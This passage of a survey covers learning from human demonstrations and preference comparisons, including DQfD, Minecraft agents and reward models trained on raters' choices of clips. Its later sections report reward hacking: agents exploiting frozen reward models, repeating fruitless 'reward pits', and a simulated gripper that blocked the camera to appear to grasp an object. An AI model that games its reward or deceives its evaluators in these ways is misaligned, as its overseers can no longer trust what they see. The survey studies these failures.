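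Minecraft, in which players gather materials and craft them into tools and buildings, is harder still. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that a player already facing a tree must attack it for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. An agent that presses or releases the attack button at random has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, which is less than one in a billion billion.

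### Learning values from a person's play

Behavioural cloning can copy a player who knows the way to the key, but it gives the agent no value estimates to keep learning from. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced an algorithm called DQfD in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, which trained a network to imitate a person and estimate values at the same time.

Like DQN, the DQfD network receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a Q-value for each of 18 joystick actions. The program stores every move in a memory called a replay buffer, as a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. It trains the network on small batches drawn from the buffer. In DQfD, the buffer initially holds only a person's moves, and the network goes through 750,000 updates on them before the agent plays at all. Each update reduces a sum of four losses:

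- The one-step loss is the square of the error that Q-learning corrects after each move.
- The ten-step loss does the same with the next ten rewards and the value of the state after them, so value spreads back from a reward ten moves at a time.
- The margin loss makes the network prefer the person's action.
- The fourth loss penalises large network weights, to discourage the network from memorising a small set of demonstrations.

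The first three count equally, and the fourth has a weight of 0.00001.

If a_E is the action that the person took, the margin loss is

max [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E)

where the maximum runs over all actions, and the margin l is 0 for the person's own action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the network values the person's action at 2.0 and another action at 2.5. With the margin, the other action counts as 3.3, so the loss is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training raises the first value and lowers the second until the person's action leads by at least 0.8, when the loss reaches zero.

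Pre-training fails without the margin loss because a demonstration contains only one action for each state it passes through. The values of all the other actions are arbitrary outputs of the untrained network. Suppose the demonstrated action in some state is really worth 1, and the network gives an action that the person never tried a value of 5. Q-learning takes the maximum, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it sets the value of the previous move to 4.95 instead of 0.99, and the error then spreads to earlier moves. An agent that was playing would soon try the overvalued action, get less reward than predicted, and correct the value. During pre-training the agent isn't playing, so it has no data to correct the error. The margin loss pushes the untried action's value below that of the demonstrated action, so Q-learning uses the value of an action that appears in the data.

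The margin loss isn't enough by itself either, because it ranks the actions within each state without making the value of one state consistent with the value of the next. The agent needs that consistency to improve by Q-learning later.

After pre-training, the agent starts to play, choosing a random action 1% of the time, and the program adds the agent's moves to the buffer. When the buffer is full, new moves replace the agent's oldest ones, but the program never deletes a demonstration. It applies the margin loss only to the demonstrator's moves, so the agent isn't trained to copy its own early mistakes.

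The program also draws demonstrations more often than their share of the buffer would suggest. Each move's priority is the size of the network's latest error on it plus a constant, which is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own moves. The program draws moves in proportion to their priority raised to the power 0.4. If the network's error is zero on both a demonstration and one of the agent's own moves, the program draws the demonstration about 16 times as often (1,000 to the power 0.4). If both errors are 1, it draws the demonstration only about 1.3 times as often. The larger constant therefore matters most for demonstrations that the network has already learned, which the program would otherwise rarely draw.

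### Results on 42 Atari games

One person played each of 42 randomly chosen games between three and twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 moves per game. If the recordings used the agent's rate of one action every four frames, that is about 6 to 84 minutes of play per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with an improved version of DQN that had no demonstrations, and with a network that only imitated the person.

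DQfD did better than the agent trained without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also had a higher mean score than pure imitation in 39 games and beat the human demonstrator's best score in 14.

The 14 games in which DQfD beat the person's best game are less impressive than they sound, because the agent without demonstrations did the same in 11 of them, according to the published scores. These include Pong and Breakout, where the person played badly. Over the whole of training, the agent without demonstrations also reached a higher best average score than DQfD in 22 of the 42 games, though often by very little. Demonstrations gave the agent a better start in almost every game, but in most games they didn't give it a lasting advantage.

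The exceptions are mainly games with rare rewards:

| Game | Person's best game | DQfD | No demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD scored 4,638 points with five recorded human games to learn from and almost nothing without them. This was a record for a learning agent at the time, but only 13% of the demonstrator's score. The previous record, 3,706, was set by an agent that used no human data and earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. In Pitfall, DQfD was the first learning agent to average more than zero, but it still did worse than plain imitation. Hero provides the strongest support for the method,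 because DQfD clearly outscored both the demonstrator and the agent without demonstrations. In Video Pinball, the agent did much better without demonstrations.

Hester and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm, in Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt the start nearly as much. They then tried three earlier ways of giving demonstrations to DQN. One merely filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start, another kept them and mixed them into each batch, and the third had an imitation loss of a different form. All three did worse than DQfD in both games, and the one with an imitation loss came closest. Storing examples of good play evidently isn't enough if nothing in the training marks the person's action as the better choice. (Later work combined DQfD with a reward model, for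 games played without the score.)

### Demonstrations from video

DQfD needs a record of every button the person pressed. An enormous number of Minecraft gameplay videos are online, but they show only the screen. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second network to infer the missing actions.

Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action taken at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than imitation, in which a network must predict what the player intends to do from past frames alone. If a block of wood breaks in the next frame, the player was almost certainly attacking it. The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings not used for training. Later tests suggested that about 100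 hours would have been enough, and Baker and colleagues estimated that a sufficient set would cost around $2,000.

They then collected about 270,000 hours of video, kept the 70,000 hours that showed ordinary play without logos or other overlays, and used the model to infer the actions. They trained a network with half a billion parameters on this data by behavioural cloning, which took nine days on 720 GPUs. The cloned agent could chop trees, swim, hunt and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it was a weak player, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with the contractors' 5.44.

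The model was mainly used as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The agent's goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which requires a long chain of intermediate items, from logs and planks to a furnace, iron and diamonds. The agent received a reward for each item in the chain. Baker and colleagues trained agents from several starting points, and the main run lasted about 1.3 million games.

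An agent that started from random weights collected almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably, as the calculation with the attack button would predict. Rewarding every intermediate item doesn't help an agent that can't reach the first one. The agent that started from the cloned network learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but it never smelted the iron. The best agent had an extra stage of cloning, on videos of the first minutes of a new game. After reinforcement learning, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did these things in 57%, 15% and 12% of games.

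Cloning gave the agent a tendency to do sensible things in a sensible order, so it came across rewards that random play would never reach. But while the agent is learning to chop wood, it gets no reward for using a furnace, and updates that improve its chopping can erase what it learned about furnaces from the videos. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty is zero when the agent's action probabilities match those of the original cloned policy, and grows as the two move apart. Without it, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, with the agent making only planks, sticks and crafting tables.

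This comparison is good evidence that demonstrations were necessary for the algorithm Baker and colleagues used, which explores by varying its own actions at random. A better way of exploring might still find the rewards without demonstrations.

### Reaching hard goals without human play

Go is the usual counterexample. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million examples. It then improved by playing against itself, and combined its network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, began with random play and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

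This shows that human examples can be unnecessary even for a very difficult skill. But Go doesn't have the problem that makes Montezuma's Revenge hard, which is that a random player never gets a first point to learn from. When two players move at random in Go, one of them still wins, so every game ends with a usable reward. The opponent is also always about as good as the learner, so wins and losses stay informative.

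*Go-Explore* (2019) dealt with that problem by keeping an archive of every location the agent had reached. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further. Its program shrinks each screen until similar ones look the same, and treats each shrunken screen as one location. It picks a location from the archive, restores the game to that point, takes random actions from there, and adds any new locations to the archive, along with the sequence of actions that led to them.

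In the example where an agent must make ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, suppose that only a correct choice leads somewhere new. An agent that can return to the furthest point it has reached needs four tries on average for each choice, or 40 in all, while an agent that always starts from the beginning needs about a million.

A stored sequence of actions works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a second phase, in which an agent played a version of the game with random disturbances and learned from the best sequences as if they were demonstrations. They used an existing algorithm that starts the agent near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point back as the agent succeeds. According to *Go-Explore*, the only difference from ordinary learning from demonstrations is that a program, not a person,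 produced the demonstrations.

The resulting agents averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, well above the best score of DQfD's human demonstrator. In Pitfall they averaged 6,954, slightly more than an average human player but far less than that demonstrator's 47,821. In bowling, the game that people had taught agents through live feedback, they reached 260 of a possible 270. When the researchers also gave the program the character's room, position, level and keys, the averages rose to 102,571 in Pitfall and 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

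These results refute the claim that an agent needs human demonstrations to solve the hardest Atari games. They also suggest that demonstrations are very useful, since the second phase depended on them. The method requires a simulator that can save and restore its state. Ecoffet and colleagues showed that a trained policy can return the agent to an earlier state instead, but the agent must still be able to make a great many attempts. In their simulated robot task, the program learned to put an object on any of four shelves in 99% of trials, but a physical robot could not undo the damage from a failed attempt, such as a broken cup.

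*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent, DreamerV3, could learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human play. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after a given action. The agent then practises mostly on sequences the network generates, so each real step in the game supplies much more training. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, on a single graphics processor. Several other algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe under the same conditions, but none found a diamond.

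Those conditions were easier than in *Video PreTraining*. DreamerV3 had simpler crafting commands, and blocks broke faster, so the agent did not need to make 60 consecutive attacks, which is hard for an agent that picks its actions partly at random. The agent also received a reward for each of twelve items on the way to the diamond. Someone who knows Minecraft chose those items, so the agent still received a good deal of human guidance through its rewards and controls. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can find diamonds without recorded play, but not that it can do so with a mouse and keyboard and no other help.

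### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

Two years later, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) returned to human recordings in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had no access to the game during training, a restriction they chose with robots in mind because a half-trained robot can do damage. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings, cloned their behaviour, and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, with a KL penalty for straying from the cloned policy. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds with the full mouse and keyboard controls and no practice in the real game.

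The same experiments cast doubt on the conclusion in *Video PreTraining* that recordings with known actions are more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than for direct imitation. An agent that cloned the relevant parts of those recordings did better than the earlier cloned agent, which had learned from many times more video with estimated actions. But the newer agent also had a different network and training loss, so its better results may not be due only to how the recordings were used.

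*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does without recordings of the players' actions. In its system, Mirror, a large video model trained on 2,946 hours of people playing Minecraft receives what the agent has just seen and generates the frames that would follow if a good player were in control. A second network predicts which action would lead to those frames, and the agent carries it out. The prediction is usually wrong at first, but each attempt pairs an action with what actually happened next, and the second network is trained on that pair.

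When the agent can't yet do something, such as break its first block, the video model keeps generating the same next step until a random variation in the agent's action produces it. The agent can then repeat the action in later games. As with Go-Explore, the agent has to find only one missing action at a time by chance, because the video model has already guided it to the right place.

| Agent | Human recordings | Further help | Result |
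|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours with actions | reward for each item, practice in the game | diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | none | reward for each item, easier controls, practice in the game | every trained agent found a diamond at least once |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with actions | item rewards from the recordings, fixed order of subgoals | diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute games |
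| Mirror, with recorded actions | about 3,000 hours with actions | rules that choose the next subgoal | diamonds in 5.5% of 60-minute games |
| Mirror, without recorded actions | 2,946 hours of video | rules that choose the next subgoal, practice in the game | iron pickaxe in 15.6% of 60-minute games, no diamonds |

Mirror and Dreamer 4, which never practised in the game, found far fewer diamonds than Video PreTraining, which practised in over a million games. Mirror succeeded in about seven of 128 games and Dreamer 4 in about seven of 1,000. These are few successes, but the difference between the two rates is too large to be luck. The two systems also chose their subgoals differently, so the video model may not account for all of the difference.

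The last row comes closest to directly testing what human play contributes. After 140 hours in the game, with no rewards and no recorded actions, Mirror made iron pickaxes about nine times as often as DreamerV3 did after the same amount of practice, although DreamerV3 had rewards and easier controls. Ryu and colleagues report that Mirror keeps a large lead when both play under DreamerV3's rules for ending a game. So an agent can do without demonstrations if its designers supply good intermediate rewards and let it practise for long enough, but in 2026 watching people play is still a much faster way to learn Minecraft with ordinary controls. The agent also no longer needs to know which buttons those people pressed, as DQfD did.

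In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's language model one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents played by writing short programs for an existing library that handles actions such as walking to a point or digging out a block. They read the results as text, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Nobody trained them specifically on Minecraft, and their instructions contained no strategy. This still shouldn't count as learning without human data, because a general language model has presumably read a great deal of what players have written about the game. The result also comes from a single run on the Easy setting.

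In the diamond and dragon tasks, a program can detect when the agent has succeeded. Ryu and colleagues also tested Mirror on tasks from BASALT, a Minecraft competition with deliberately vague goals. One task is to make a beautiful waterfall and take a picture of it from a good position. Even with unlimited practice, an agent could not discover this goal from the game's events, because no inventory item indicates that a waterfall is beautiful, so the recordings have to define the task as well as show how to do it. After watching people's videos of the task and practising for five hours, Mirror succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 100% for people. On two other tasks, building an animal pen and building a house in the style of a village, neither Mirror nor any other learning agent in the comparison ever succeeded.

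## Comparing video clips: a simulated backflip and Atari games played without the score

A person can choose the more beautiful of two waterfalls, even though no program can check whether a waterfall is beautiful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned choices of this kind into a reward. They asked people to compare short video clips and trained a reward model on the answers. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and the model supplied the reward for all of it. TAMER and COACH, by contrast, need a trainer who watches while the agent learns, which is impractical when the agent needs thousands of hours of practice.

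### From a choice to a reward

A rater watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The rater can also declare a tie. If the rater answers "can't tell", the program discards the pair.

The reward model is a neural network that outputs a number for each step of a clip. Adding these numbers up gives a predicted total, S₁ for the first clip and S₂ for the second. The model's probability that the rater will prefer the first clip is

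P = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way of deriving scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings follow the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the predicted totals are 3.0 and 2.0, then

P = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / 27.47 = 0.73

so the model expects the rater to choose the first clip 73% of the time. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same answer. Because only the difference counts, the zero point is arbitrary, and the program rescales the model's outputs to an average of 0 and a fixed spread before the agent learns from them.

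Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the pairs:

L = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

Here μ is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 if the rater chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. For the pair above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first clip and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Each training step moves S₁ in proportion to μ − P, which is +0.27 in the first case and −0.73 in the second, so the model changes more when it predicted the wrong clip.

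The rater doesn't say which moment decided the choice, so training pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip equally. As with the button presses in Deep TAMER, the credit becomes more accurate over many judgements. In the table-tennis game Pong, images of the ball passing the opponent occur mostly in clips that raters prefer, so their predicted reward rises. Images of the ball in mid-court occur equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so their predicted reward stays near the average.

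People also press the wrong key, and the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when one clip is much better. If the totals differ by 10, the model gives the worse clip a 0.00005 probability of being chosen, so a single slip adds 10 to the loss. Training would distort the reward to make that one answer more probable. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which means replacing P with 0.9P + 0.05. The same slip then adds about 3 to the loss.

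Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, although scores seem to carry more information. On simulated robots, comparisons worked better even without human inconsistency. A reward model that learned only which clip had the higher reward did much better than one that learned each clip's exact reward, probably because the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

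### Acting, asking and retraining

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent practises while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. The second cuts clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends pairs of them to a rater. The third keeps retraining the reward model on the rater's answers, and the updated model supplies the agent's next rewards.

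In the Atari experiments, the first 500 comparisons were between clips of random play. The rest were spread throughout training, at a rate that had halved after 5 million steps and fallen to about one eleventh of its initial value by the end, at 50 million. This schedule gives the agent a usable reward early on and still leaves some comparisons for situations it reaches only later.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the rater's answers and averaged their outputs. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the rater the ones the three models disagreed on most. This was meant to make each answer more informative, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

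The comparisons had to be the agent's only guidance, so the researchers covered the score on the screen with a black patch. They also hid the end of each game from the agent, because it could learn that dying is bad if it saw the game stop when the player died.

The raters were mostly contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen", judging only what the clip showed and ignoring how the agent had got there. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. Clips worked much better than single images, partly because people shown a very short clip spent most of their time working out what was going on.

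### The backflip

A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to describe in terms of joint angles and speeds. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do one using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, Hopper practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time.

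The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and two other measurements. It produced a backflip, but OpenAI judged it much less elegant than the one learned from feedback. The comparison was informal, and the researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so the result isn't evidence of how well an outsider would do. Still, it shows that an hour of simple choices between clips can replace a formula that experts find tedious to write.

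The same procedure produced two other behaviours. After 800 comparisons, a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars much of the time. Enduro's score rewards overtaking, so the agent can only have learned this goal from the raters.

To measure the method more precisely, Christiano and colleagues tested it on eight standard robot tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. They also replaced the human rater with a program that always chose the clip with more real reward. With 1,400 of these simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. They suggest that the model learned to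 reward whatever usually comes just before a high reward, which would give the agent credit for progress sooner.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents needed more labels than the backflip did. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, which took around five hours per game. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so raters saw 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%.

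In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the score. In Seaquest and Q*bert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never caught up.

Human comparisons usually did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer. Mistakes are one likely reason. The contractors may also have judged by different standards, and they worked at uneven times, so some stretches of training got many labels and others few. (There was only one run per game with human labels, against three with simulated ones, so small differences mean little.)

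In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the agent trained on the score. An untrained agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. Raters tended to prefer clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, and these preferences rewarded the agent for partial progress.

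Christiano and colleagues estimated that a training run cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for labels at the US minimum wage. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) nevertheless criticizes the method for needing thousands of labels and someone available throughout training.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons don't solve the exploration problem that makes Montezuma's Revenge so hard. If the agent never gets past the first few obstacles, all its clips look much the same, and the rater has nothing useful to choose between. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore started the agent off with demonstrations. They used the recordings made for DQfD and most of the algorithm itself. Training went as follows:

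1. The program pretrains the policy on the demonstrations.
2. The agent plays, and a rater compares 500 pairs of clips from its games.
3. In some runs, the program also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one. This adds 1,000 automatic labels at no human cost.
4. The program trains the reward model on the labels so far, then pretrains the policy again. The second round is necessary because Q-learning needs a reward for every demonstrated move, and until now there was no trained model to supply one.
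5. The agent plays 100,000 steps, the rater compares some of the new clips, and the program updates the reward model. This cycle repeats 500 times.

The program stores past moves in memory without their rewards and uses the reward model to calculate the rewards each time it trains on a move. As the reward model improves, the rewards for past moves improve as well.

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, of which 6,300 came during the main loop. Ibarz and colleagues also tried schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most of the labels were simulated from the game's score, which the agent never received.

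With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. With more labels, they did so in every game except Private Eye, a detective game. The following scores are for the full schedule with automatic labels:

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Demonstrations and comparisons | DQfD with the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
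| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The results in Pong and Enduro, which Ibarz and colleagues describe as superhuman, are less impressive than that word suggests, because the demonstrator was poor at both games and lost at Pong by eight points on average. DQfD's results, in the last column, are a stricter standard, and the agent fell short of them in seven games. But DQfD received the score at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's play.

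Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Without them, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they had. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, made a clear difference.

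Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours and 3,400 take about four and a half. Recording the demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game. But the estimate relies mostly on simulated labels, and human labels were worse in some games, so the real saving is less certain.

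### Games where guidance did harm

In Enduro, agents that had only comparisons scored about 1,600, against 1,200 for those that also had demonstrations and automatic labels. DQfD trains the policy to imitate the demonstrator throughout training, and the demonstrator played Enduro badly. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased out this imitation, the agent improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it depended on the demonstrations.

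Automatic labels had a similar effect in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The best strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The demonstrator never did this, and every automatic label ranked the demonstrator's play above the agent's.

The comparisons hurt the agent's performance in Private Eye. Points are so rare in this game that most pairs of clips contain none, and the simulated rater declares a tie. This left the reward model with few informative labels to learn from, and its poor guidance probably led the agent away from a good starting policy. Automatic labels prevented this by adding many clear preferences for skilled play. With them, the agent even outscored DQfD trained on the real score.

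Seaquest went wrong for a different reason. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and no agent learned to do so. The agent received a small penalty when a game ended, but it gained more by staying under water and shooting enemies for longer. Bringing divers to the surface earns many points, but comparisons convey this badly. A clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when each is compared with a clip worth 10. The model can learn how large a reward is only if other pairs happen to place it above rewards of intermediate size.

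### When raters and the score disagree

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the runs that used both demonstrations and comparisons, this time with labels from contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning. Human labels did better than simulated ones only in BeamRider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The researchers compared the reward that each model predicted with the points the agent actually scored, first over 25 steps and then over 1,000. In Q*bert, the model trained on human labels could not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip. This made little difference over 1,000 steps, where its predictions agreed well with the score. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, its predictions did not agree with the score even over 1,000 steps.

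In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, understandably, since a hit is often the best thing that happens in a 1.7-second clip. But an agent trained on this preference sometimes let the ball drop because the game then restarted with a ball that was easy to hit.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death. Reaching the key involves dangerous jumps, which an agent that mainly avoids dying has no reason to attempt, so the resulting policy was passive. The raters' preference was understandable, since most people would consider a death bad and the 2017 instructions had described a clip that shows one as "definitely bad".

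Raters also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour indefinitely. Suppose that raters prefer clips of the character walking towards a ladder. The reward model receives only the last four images, so the reward it gives cannot depend on whether the character has already walked there ten times. The agent can step back and approach again for the same reward, as it could in the corridor where the trainer praised every step forward.

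The same kind of encouragement had worked in Enduro in 2017, perhaps because an agent that keeps closing in on the car ahead will eventually overtake it, whereas an agent can keep approaching a ladder without ever climbing it. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations guide exploration more consistently than raters' preferences do.

### Mistakes in the labels

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of the human labels were wrong. To measure the effect of mistakes separately from differences of opinion, they made the simulated rater give wrong answers at several fixed rates. At the human error rate, the agent's performance fell only a little in most games but fell badly in Montezuma's Revenge, which partly explains why human labels failed there.

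The likely reason is again that points are rare. Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs, and only 10 contain a clip of the agent reaching the key. The other 990 should be ties. If 5% of the answers are wrong, and each error on a tied pair is recorded as a preference, the model receives about 50 meaningless preferences alongside 9 or 10 genuine ones. In Pong, where something worth judging happens every few seconds, genuine preferences would easily outnumber mistaken ones.

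The allowance for random answers in the loss limits how far a single slip can distort the reward. It doesn't help with the raters' preference for hitting the ball, because those answers were consistent and the model learned them accurately. More labels of the same kind would only have made the model more certain. (A further complication, which this experiment doesn't cover, is that raters may never agree with each other.)

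### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

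A reward model is reliable only in situations like those in its training clips, which all came from the demonstrations or the original agent's games. A new agent learns in a different order and reaches other situations, where the model's predictions are little better than guesses. Some are too high, and an agent that maximises predicted reward will find those situations and return to them. Overvalued actions that nobody had tried caused a similar problem in DQfD's pre-training.

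Ibarz and colleagues add that the models were less accurate over short periods than over long ones. For example, a model might give its reward just before the character picks up an object instead of at the pickup. Over 1,000 steps of normal play, this error doesn't show up, because the approach and the pickup occur equally often. But an agent can exploit it by repeatedly approaching the object without picking it up.

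The original agents had also found loopholes, and their scores sometimes dropped for a while as their predicted reward rose. But once an agent used a loophole often, the rater saw clips of it and preferred others, so the next update lowered its predicted reward. DAgger corrects an imitating policy in much the same way, by having the expert choose actions for the states that the policy itself reaches.

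Christiano and colleagues saw the same failure when they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rallies endlessly. The early clips presumably taught the model that missing the ball is bad, but they came from random play, which rarely wins a point.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only after labelling had stopped, and concluded that continued human feedback is an effective safeguard in Atari games. Their conclusion is well supported for loopholes the rater can recognise. But in Pong and Breakout, the agents kept dropping the ball even though the raters labelled until the end, because the raters had asked for the behaviour that was rewarded.

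Sometimes the rater cannot see that anything is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

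### More information from each judgement

A comparison records which clip a rater preferred but not why. If a rater rejects a clip in which a car cuts a corner across the grass, the choice doesn't show whether the rater objected to the grass, the speed or the path through the bend. The model needs many more comparisons to separate these explanations. Two studies from 2026 asked raters for their reasons.

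Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used a car racing game in which driving on the grass counted as unsafe. They trained a world model on recordings of the game. A person then drove inside this learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately made mistakes so that the clips would include dangerous situations. This partly makes up for collecting all the labels in advance.

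For each pair, the rater said whether each clip was safe, and chose between them only if both were. If only one was safe, its label μ was 1. If both were, the preferred clip's label was 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when P is also 0.75, which happens when the clips' total predicted rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, a larger difference always reduces the loss, so training keeps pushing the totals apart. The model therefore learns to treat leaving the road as much worse than driving slowly.

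Giving reasons raised the average time per pair from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds, or from 59 to 66 minutes for all 500 pairs. The car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the car trained on plain comparisons, and it slowed down before bends. It also covered less of the track, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much the user cares about speed.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested deliberate errors. When they changed 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, the version with reasons lost only a little performance, while the version with plain comparisons did much worse. Errors on those pairs can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75. But when they changed answers for pairs with an unsafe clip, the version with reasons broke down once more than 15% were wrong. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the damage depended on which labels were wrong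 as well as how many.

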